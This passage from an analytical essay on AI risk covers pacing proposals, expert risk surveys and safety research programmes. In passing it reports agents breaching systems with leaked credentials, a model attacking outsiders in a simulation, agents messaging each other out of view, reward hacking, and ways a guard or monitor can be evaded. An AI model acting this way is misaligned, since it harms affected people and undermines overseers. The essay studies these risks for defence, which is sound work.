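Slowing development would limit how far AI advances while safeguards are being built. If safeguards take a year and task length doubles every eight months instead of every four, task length grows 2.8-fold in that year instead of 8-fold. Slower progress also leaves more time between the first signs of a failure and the arrival of models in which the same failure could do irreversible damage. This only holds if safety work does not slow down equally. Safety researchers need capable models to study and to help them, which is why Amodei would exempt safety work from the waiting period.

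He also argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time could not act as agents or deceive anyone effectively, so researchers could learn little from them about the failures of later systems. Today's models do fail in such ways, and he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is sensible for alignment but weaker for measures that do not depend on studying a model, such as repairing hospital software or checking orders for synthetic DNA, which would have benefited from an earlier start.

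Delay also does harm if AI speeds up medical research, because each year of delay means deaths that earlier treatments would have prevented. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Weighing such deaths against the risk of a catastrophe would require knowing how likely the catastrophe is and how much a delay would lower that probability, and nobody has measured either. A slowdown aimed at the few most capable models would at least leave people free to use existing ones for research.

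The main practical objection to a pause is that rivals could catch up. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, a six-week pause gives up nearly half the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei therefore wants to combine slower development with tighter limits on exports of advanced chips to China and better protection against model theft and copying. He calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

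The objection weakens if the followers depend on the leaders. Some developers improve their models through distillation, training them on the outputs of a stronger model. The more they rely on this, the more a slowdown by a few leading companies will slow them too. To the extent that they make their own advances, however, they will close the gap, and the open-weight deadline will arrive on about the same date as before.

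Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Amodei overstates the problem with China and that the United States has enough of a lead to take precautions. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined. An answer would separate two easily confused questions, whether rivals would join a pause and whether progress should stop even if they did. Amodei's belief that AI can be built safely is relevant to the second question, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief in Amodei's essay.

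Even companies that want to slow down may not do so. OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Suppose two companies each value both slowing down at 3, both racing at 1, and being the only one to slow down at 0. If racing alone is worth 2, each company will slow down once it can check that the other is doing the same, and embedded evaluators could make that check possible. If racing alone is worth 4, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so checking is not enough and an enforceable rule is needed.

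In September Amodei hoped that companies could set standards voluntarily while legislators worked on a law. By November he was arguing that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignores the standards could endanger the public. Evaluators may also have trouble checking on the companies, though that is a simpler task. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic employees since mid-October. Mowshowitz says that the laboratories have not fully provided the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

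Others object to letting the companies decide at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic is currently ahead and was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would benefit the leader. This is a good reason to give the decision to a regulator, though it does not show that a slower pace would be less safe. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, reported that OpenAI, which Karpf describes as behind, had made a similar appeal a few days earlier.

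Governments have so far refused to slow AI development. According to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected the idea in September, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese state newspaper called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's development. The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the White House signed a voluntary accord with leading companies that encourages outside evaluation. Neither measure limits how fast anyone may build more capable models.

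US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei and have proposed a permanent ban on AI systems too powerful for people to control. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes safety experts who doubt that Amodei's plan would stop the most dangerous advances. A permanent ban would avoid the need to set a new threshold for each generation, but somebody would still have to decide which systems count as uncontrollable before they were built. According to Punto Informatico, the new Congress's Democratic majority makes some kind of AI law more likely, although Trump could veto it.

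## What experts and the public expect

Since nobody can measure how likely an AI catastrophe is, researchers have asked AI scientists, forecasters and the public for their estimates.

### Estimates from AI researchers

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest in a series of surveys that the research project has run since 2016. The results appeared in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, well before the Hugging Face breach. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis included 1,580 respondents after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake.

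The best-known question is how likely future progress in AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high figures. The median had doubled from 5% in the 2023 survey, while the mean had risen only about two points, from 16.2%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%.

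Other respondents, chosen at random, got one of two narrower versions of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that one asked only about catastrophes due to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the other only about the next 100 years. In 2023 one narrower version had a median of 10%, twice the median for the general question. A narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one that includes it, so the difference must come from the wording or from who got which version.

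AI researchers can be optimistic overall and still give high estimates of the risk. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that 68% of respondents to its 2023 survey thought machines that outperform people were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

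Researchers agree more about safety research than about the pace of development. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that the share who wanted society to give safety research more priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022. In the latest survey it was 72%. But when respondents were asked which pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster progress, 34% slower and 29% the current speed.

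### Who answers, and how the question is worded

In the latest survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome at 10% or more, but only 10% of the people invited responded. If nothing were known about those who did not respond, the share of all invitees who hold this view could be anywhere from about 5% to 95%.

Self-selection can have a very large effect. For example, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the question to an audience at Harvard who had chosen to attend, and their median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%.

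AI Impacts took several steps to avoid this problem. Its 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. People who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median as everyone else, 5%. This is good evidence that people already worried about AI did not produce the result. It also means many answers were quick guesses, although AI Impacts says people who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

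Some critics object to the survey questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective.

An open question does give a different picture. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in the summer of 2024. They invited 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3% of those who answered the question named existential risk. The two surveys are compatible, because somebody who gives human extinction a 10% chance at some unspecified time may still worry most about fake news this year. (O’Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, and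 AI Impacts puts it at 4%. The first figure counts everyone who started the survey and the second matches the number in the final analysis.)

The format in which people give a probability may matter even more. AI Impacts describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023) in which one group first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts points out that nobody seems to have repeated this result, and that a person who means one in a million would sooner write 0% or 1% than 5%. The second point is a fair reply to the idea that people merely round up. But if the effect is real, we can't assume that either format reveals what people actually believe.

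### Misuse compared with loss of control

The extinction question combines misuse and misalignment, but several surveys also covered them separately. The most useful is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), because it measured both on the same scale. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. After each round they could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their ratings. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm to society by 2030.

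The most recent survey is a small one by the news site Cybernews. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 103 researchers answered it online between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* gives their views on the main danger of the next ten years.

| Survey | What it measured | Misuse | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
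| Saeri and colleagues, no new safeguards | Average estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 21% | About 17% |
| Saeri and colleagues, practical safeguards | Same | 12% | 9% |
| AI Impacts' 2024 survey, as Portfolio reports it | Share with substantial or extreme concern over 30 years | 69–72% (dangerous groups obtaining powerful tools) | 46% (powerful AI with badly set goals) |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Share naming it as their one main worry | 10.6% | 4.0% |
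| Cybernews, as Alliancy reports it | Share calling it the main danger | 37.9% | Below 28.2% |

Misuse ranks first in every row. The gap is wide when people say what worries them and narrower when they estimate probabilities. In the first row, the gap could easily be due to chance, since the 95% interval for misuse runs from 15% to 27.5%. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues also expected practical safeguards to reduce both risks by nearly half, but few safety engineers would accept the risk that remains. The survey described these safeguards only as "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts", so each expert may have imagined something different.

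Many of the harms that experts expect involve no bad intent by a person or an AI system. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel what might cause a major AI disaster. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the most common answers were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon were less common answers.

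### What forecasters expect from faster progress

The institute's panel includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting other events. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Their answers depended heavily on how fast AI would progress up to 2030.

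| Median expert estimate of such a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress: AI remains a capable assistant | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, which is the central claim of the lag argument. However, the two scenarios differ in how capable AI is by 2030 as well as in how fast it gets there, so the fivefold difference by 2100 does not show how much developing the same technology more slowly would help.

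Combining these figures into one overall risk would require knowing how likely each scenario is. In an earlier report by the institute, the panel predicted that 23% of its own members would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. The report's wording made this look like the probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* records that the institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected.

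Different panels also give estimates that are hard to reconcile. The institute's median expert gave a 62% chance that a single event caused by AI would lead to at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happened, the panel gave a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks alone, though their deadline was about a year earlier and their threshold for deaths was far higher. Part of the difference may be because Saeri and colleagues report means, which a few high answers can raise, and also count harms such as the collapse of democracy.

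*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas human researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models probably learned from published surveys, so their answers, though close together, add almost no independent evidence.

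### What the public thinks

The public is less hopeful about AI than experts are. Portfolio cites a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of AI experts, but only 17% of American adults, expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their results with a 2023 British government survey: 28% of the public and 9% of researchers thought the risks outweighed the benefits.

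Yet the public thinks a major disaster is less likely than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, members of the public gave it a 35% chance, while experts gave it 62%. One likely reason is that the public expects AI to advance more slowly, as it did in 71% of the institute's forecasts. People can doubt that a technology will improve their lives without believing it is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

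NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing its development. The combined figure does not show how many supported each policy. In the same poll, 65% wanted American companies to pace development even if China would not agree to do the same.

### Prominent researchers who disagree

Paul Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. In the lectures that Christiano and Wiblin published in November 2026, he hopes the real probability is much lower, because developers will take more care. He still considers the risk exceptionally high under realistic policies, and thinks much of the risk falls within three years. He stresses that any such number is subjective, since there is no quantitative model to calculate it from and no set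 of similar events to compare it with.

He argues for three claims that are easier to examine than his number. They are that training produces systems that pursue high scores, that punishing cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly, and that AI will soon speed up AI research. Experiments and the Hugging Face case give the first two some support. The idea that such habits would grow into an attempt to take control is a prediction about systems that do not yet exist.

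Other well-known estimates concern different outcomes, so they cannot be compared directly with his. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable. Yoshua Bengio spoke in 2023 of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He said this before today's agents existed and may have changed his mind since.

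People who have worked at AI companies also differ in their estimates of the risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes interviews in which Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, a figure he considers absurdly high. The non-profit that conducted the interviews acknowledges that it found its subjects through its own contacts and that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

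Experts also disagree when the list of names is less selective. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put it at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

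Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who used to lead Meta's AI research, argues that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of researchers thought that general human-level AI would need a fundamental breakthrough, and 69.6% thought superintelligence would. If they are right, a takeover is further off than Christiano fears. But misuse does not require such a breakthrough, and the Hugging Face attack happened without one.

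The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see AI as a "normal" technology, whose risks society can manage largely by familiar means as it spreads. O'Donovan and colleagues think most researchers see AI much the same way, because those researchers worry mainly about how people will use it. Their survey supports that description of researchers' worries, but it cannot show whether familiar means will work fast enough.

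The essay in Breakthrough Journal calls misalignment an incoherent idea, because people apply the word both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys its instructions. DeepMind's definitions avoid this problem by classing the first case as misuse. The essay is more persuasive when it objects to human extinction as the standard for AI safety. A nuclear war that AI helped to start might kill hundreds of millions of people and still not count as a safety failure by that standard. The essay argues that the focus on extinction has drawn attention away from likelier disasters, especially those in which people misuse AI.

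### How far to trust the forecasts

No forecaster has a track record of predicting AI takeovers, because no takeover has happened. Someone who is good at predicting elections may be no better than others at estimating a 2% risk over 75 years, and even a perfect estimate would be almost impossible to confirm. Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check, and researchers have often predicted slower progress than occurred.

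AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers saw an even chance of this by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest. In eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. These dates may still prove too early or too late, but since the forecasts kept moving in one direction, researchers were probably too slow to take in the evidence. The answers also depend on wording. When AI Impacts asked in the latest survey when all occupations could be automated, the answer was 2098.

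Some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. In 2023 the researchers gave at least an even chance that AI could fine-tune a language model without help by 2028. Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did so hundreds of times in 2026, which is early but does not clearly show that the forecast was wrong. AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve its simulated company network, and it was plainly wrong.

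Governments can also act sooner than a panel expects. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 25% chance that the American, British or European authorities would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The order did not count as restricting a release because the models were already available, so the forecast remained open.

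Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expects major security incidents as early as 2027 if companies and governments do not improve their defences. People will soon be able to check this warning, but it would be hard to judge if defences did improve, because a year without major incidents could mean that the warning was wrong or that it worked.

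People who underestimate AI's progress do not necessarily underestimate its danger, because safeguards may also improve faster than expected. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts linked faster progress to greater danger. They put the chance of a catastrophe this century nearer 10% than 2% if progress up to 2030 is closer to their rapid scenario than to their slow one.

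## Research programmes and what each could settle

Forecasts of AI risk differ partly because some technical questions are still open, such as whether a safeguard can survive retraining and whether one AI system can reliably supervise another. Researchers in several funded programmes are trying to answer these questions. The broadest attempt to rank them is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of leading AI companies, government safety institutes and universities. The contributors did not agree on every priority, and they left out research on policy.

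The 2025 edition divides the research into three areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it and verifying the result. Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when something goes wrong. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth area, because the growing number of incidents convinced the contributors that prevention alone was not enough.

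Resilience works without the cooperation of whoever built the AI system. A hospital that repairs its software quickly and keeps offline copies of its records is better protected against both a criminal with an altered open-weight model and a rogue agent. But each kind of harm needs its own preparations, and people can't prepare for an attack they haven't imagined. Some of the public funding is also modest. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports grants of up to £200,000 each for research on how AI affects systems such as health care and energy grids.

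For some harms, more research is not the main need. The Singapore Consensus judges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. On sexual images of children, for example, its contributors consider the science comparatively mature. They think the main obstacles are that companies have not adopted common standards and that people can remove the safeguards.

### Programmes against misuse

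The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies safeguards against misuse largely by trying to defeat them. In its most encouraging result, the time experts needed to jailbreak a leading model rose from ten minutes to over seven hours, but this result concerns only biology. If AISI repeated the test on every major release and found a similar rise for cyberattacks, that would be strong evidence that safeguards are not falling behind. A drop back to minutes on more capable models would be evidence that they are.

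AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has an initiative on standards for AI agents. One aim of such standards is to give agents credentials, so that investigators can trace an action to the agent that took it. Credentials would not identify an agent whose operator wants to hide. The Singapore Consensus reports that some popular agents already ignore a simpler convention, the file listing what automated visitors to a website may do.

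Competing developers discuss safeguards at the Frontier Model Forum. Its brief on biological misuse includes experimental ideas, such as training a model on plausible but wrong instructions for dangerous procedures, so that anyone who follows them fails, or slowing down or misleading suspected attackers without telling them. Both could harm honest researchers, who would get wrong answers without knowing it. The brief does not recommend any particular combination of safeguards, because measuring how well they withstand new attacks is still a research problem. The Forum could help most with that problem by having its members run the same attacks on their complete systems and publish the results.

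For open-weight models, the Singapore Consensus calls for ways to erase dangerous knowledge so that retraining cannot easily restore it. Until such methods exist, filtering the training data remains the strongest protection. Success would be easy to recognise, because an outside team given a fixed amount of data and computing power would try to restore the dangerous ability and fail.

The contributors consider this urgent. They expect some developers to soon release open-weight models with scientific abilities close to those of models that other companies now guard. They think a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible within months or years. These forecasts are based on judgement rather than measurement. The largest public laboratory trial found that AI gave novices no significant benefit, but it was small and tested models from mid-2025.

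Companies that sell synthetic DNA could stop some attacks even if every safeguard in the model had failed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that AI developers share what they learn about misuse with these companies and help them build better screening tools. It matters a great deal how many suppliers take part. Suppose that 20 suppliers each miss 5% of dangerous orders, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them would accept a given order is

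1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If suppliers told each other about suspicious orders, the first refusal could protect all 20. Researchers could measure progress by placing harmless test orders with many suppliers and counting how many they fill.

The equivalent for software is to repair flaws before attackers use them. AI now helps people find many more flaws, so the Singapore Consensus calls for faster ways to develop and install fixes. The best measure of success would be the time between a flaw's discovery and its repair in places like hospitals and power stations. Programmers can also write software that provably lacks certain flaws, which is now the main aim of a British programme that began with a different aim.

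### Safeguarded AI changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 to put the idea of Guaranteed Safe AI into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan centred on a "gatekeeper", a system that would check an AI system's proposals mathematically before they took effect. ARIA hoped to build a consensus that nobody should use powerful AI without one.

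In November 2025 ARIA called off its search for a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper. David Dalrymple, the director at the time, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that leading models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work, almost a third of the programme's budget, to mathematical software tools. It later cancelled a planned round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids. ARIA had once thought that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, but it no longer did.

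Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to strengthen societal resilience, starting with cybersecurity.

The tools rely on the fact that it is often much easier to check a proof than to find one. For example, suppose a controller has to keep an electricity grid at a target frequency, and let *x* be the deviation from the target. A possible certificate that the controller works is the function

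*V*(*x*) = *x*².

If the controller halves the deviation every second, *V* falls to a quarter of its value each time. Since *V* keeps shrinking by the same factor, the deviation must die away. A real grid controlled by a neural network would need a far more complicated function, and AI agents might have to search for a long time to find one. A small, trusted program could then check the function with much less computation, so nobody would have to trust the agents that found it. People would still have to make sure that the model of the grid and the definition of "safe" were right.

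The approach has worked on a small scale. In HACMS, an American military research programme, attackers made sustained attempts to break into real systems, including a helicopter, and Ammann reports that the verified components withstood them. But proofs have taken much more work as software gets larger, and ARIA is betting that AI agents can do that work. Dalrymple's example of a first product is a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

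This change is sensible for a programme that ends in 2027, but it drops the part that addressed rogue systems most directly. A verified firewall would resist a human attacker and a rogue agent equally well, but it would not stop either from using a valid password. The agents in the Hugging Face incident started with working credentials that someone had left on the internet.

Ammann defines success narrowly, as credible demonstrations before the programme ends, and expects other people to produce the most important applications later. By that definition, the programme would be hard to call a failure in 2027. The funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 allows a clearer test, because some teams will build and verify security-critical components and others will attack them. The approach will have failed if the attackers get in through a flaw that the proof should have ruled out, or if each proof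 still takes experts years of work.

### Research on training and predicting behaviour

Most of the public money for preventing misalignment itself comes through other programmes. AISI's Alignment Project funds research on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control. A government announcement of February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, valued the fund at £27 million and reported that its first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. According to AISI, grants have ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers can also get computing power and advice from its alignment team.

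*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reports more than 800 applications, so fewer than one in 13 succeeded. The projects range from mathematics to economics and cognitive science, and the organisers planned a second round for the summer. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The money is useful, but OpenAI has an interest in which questions researchers ask, so AISI should disclose whether funders influence which projects are chosen.

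The first grants are less than a year old, and no single result from the 60 projects could settle whether alignment is achievable. A reasonable test would be whether developers adopt any of the methods and whether those methods still work on models released after the research ended.

The Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, takes a more theoretical approach. Its researchers look for ways to explain a neural network's behaviour precisely enough to estimate how often it will do something rare, without having to observe it in a test. This would help because, by the rule of three, ruling out very rare failures takes an impractical number of tests. Researchers could check such a method on failures that are common enough to count, and it would have failed if it did no better than random testing. If its estimates were right for failures that happen once in a thousand uses, there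 would be some reason, though not proof, to trust it for those that happen once in a billion.

The developers' own teams have the most money and the earliest access to new models. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide, 2026), Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or at least $200 million a year each. Safeguarded AI's budget is about £17 million a year. The article also repeats a film's claim that more than 20,000 people work on human-level AI and fewer than 200 specifically on safety. The second number is difficult to reconcile with Anthropic's plan to move over 100 more employees to safety and security, so it probably uses a narrow definition.

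GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and OpenAI's next models would be especially informative about the cause. If they are more capable but easier to monitor, the decline would look like a fixable design problem. If they are even harder to monitor, it would look more like a consequence of capability.

### A guard that takes no actions

Yoshua Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals or taking actions. One proposed use of such a system is to guard an ordinary AI agent. One of the Alignment Project's first grants funds LawZero's work on it, according to Griffin.

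1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would violate any plausible interpretation of the safety rules.
3. If the probability is above a set threshold, the action is blocked.

The words "any plausible interpretation" could make a large difference. In AISI's supply-chain simulation, most of Astra's attacks happened when its instructions did not specify whether the internet was in scope. At least one plausible reading of those instructions forbids attacking outsiders, so a good guard would have stopped those attacks.

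The threshold has to be very low. If an agent takes *N* actions and the guard allows each one only when its probability of harm is at most *t*, the expected number of harmful actions is at most *N* × *t*. With a million actions and a threshold of 1 in 1,000, that limit is 1,000. A threshold of one in a million reduces it to one but blocks more harmless actions. The limit holds only if the guard's estimates are accurate, and by the rule of three, confirming a rate of one in a million by testing would take three million test cases without harm. An agent trying to cause harm would also look for actions that the guard wrongly classifies as safe.

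Ball and colleagues object that the guard has to be as intelligent as the agent, which they say is acknowledged in the original proposal. This raises the question of why developers who had such a guard would still use the untrusted agent. Ball and colleagues also prove, under a cryptographic assumption, that a malicious model can exist whose harmful outputs no efficient filter can recognise, even a filter with more computing power than the model.

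A system that only answers questions does not complete tasks, and developers who put it in a loop that carries out its answers have built another agent. The guard can be much weaker when the agent has to supply a proof, as with the grid controller, but only where people can state exactly what has to be proved. They cannot yet do that for "harmless". The theorem concerns a specially constructed model, so it does not establish how well a Scientist AI would perform against real agents.

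The objection is stronger as a point about cost and timing. If a guard must be as capable as its agent, each new generation of agents will need a new generation of guards on the same day. A company would have to pay for both, and competitors could save money by leaving the guard out. LawZero could answer much of this objection by showing that a guard's probabilities remain accurate when a more capable agent is trying to mislead it.

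### When safety research helps the wrong people

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censors. The methods that make a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb can also make it refuse to discuss a massacre. They cite a report that China's internet regulator requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Private owners can do something similar. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from Grok, his company's model, and its tone soon changed.

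This is good evidence that censors use alignment methods. It is less clear how much safety research has helped them, since governments were censoring search engines long before language models existed. Future research could help them more. Because restoring a missing fact is harder than removing a refusal, filtering training data is both the most durable protection for an open-weight model and the most durable kind of censorship.

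Ball and Hackemann would let alignment research continue, and they call for competition between models, better audits and public education. Developers could also publish which subjects they filter out and which they train a model to refuse, so outsiders can check that a list of dangerous subjects contains pathogens and not political events.

Safety research may also speed up the development of more capable AI. The Singapore Consensus warns against "safetywashing", which means using safety to justify work that does not make AI safer on balance. It gives the example of research on supervising systems too complex for people to oversee, which companies could use to build such systems sooner.

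Dalrymple told ARIA that AI companies want difficult new tasks for training their models and could get them by using the Safeguarded AI programme's free tools. He considers this a benefit to both sides. A proof has to cover every case, so a model in training cannot earn the reward by passing only the tests, as in reward hacking. But a model that gets better at proofs will probably also get better at other demanding work, including finding flaws in software.

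Whether such research makes people safer on balance depends partly on whether companies would have done it anyway. If they would, public funding adds little risk but also little safety. Screening DNA orders, reporting incidents and independently checking developers' claims do much less to improve models, so they are safer choices for a funder worried about speeding up AI development.

### Evaluators inside the companies

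An outside evaluator usually gets a few days to test a finished model, while an embedded evaluator works inside the company and can see how the model developed. For example, OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another during ordinary training tasks in May 2026. Someone testing the finished model could easily have missed this, but it was in the training records. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that embedded access allows deeper study of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices.

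Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The White House accord also commits Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI to outside evaluation, but it is voluntary and does not require them to give evaluators this access.

Anthropic first named Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic pays for this directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet.

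METR's arrangement with Anthropic is more independent. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, describes the arrangement as the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, make narrow assessments and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission.

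OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research is more restrictive, according to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, especially about what the evaluators can publish.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems |
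| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the company can ask to remove | Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |

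METR, like Apollo, can comment publicly on what the company removes. OpenAI's arrangement also includes Goodfire, which will study models' internal activity during training.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* (2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who says that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory. He is right that they cannot read everything, but the importance of this depends on how common a problem is. If evaluators examine a randomly chosen fraction *f* of the training tasks, and *k* tasks contain a certain fault, their chance of seeing it at least once is

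1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ.

If a small team examines 2% of the tasks, it has a 98% chance of finding a fault that affects 200 of them, but only an 18% chance of finding one that affects ten. It can find widespread faults, such as rewards for cheating, but will probably miss a rare failure or a well-hidden backdoor. AI agents could help read the tasks, though they showed poor judgement in the Hugging Face investigation.

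The first reports will show whether evaluators can publish unfavourable findings that the company had not already disclosed. A report without such findings would be harder to interpret. A company could plant harmless faults in its records to measure how much evaluators miss.

### Where the gaps are

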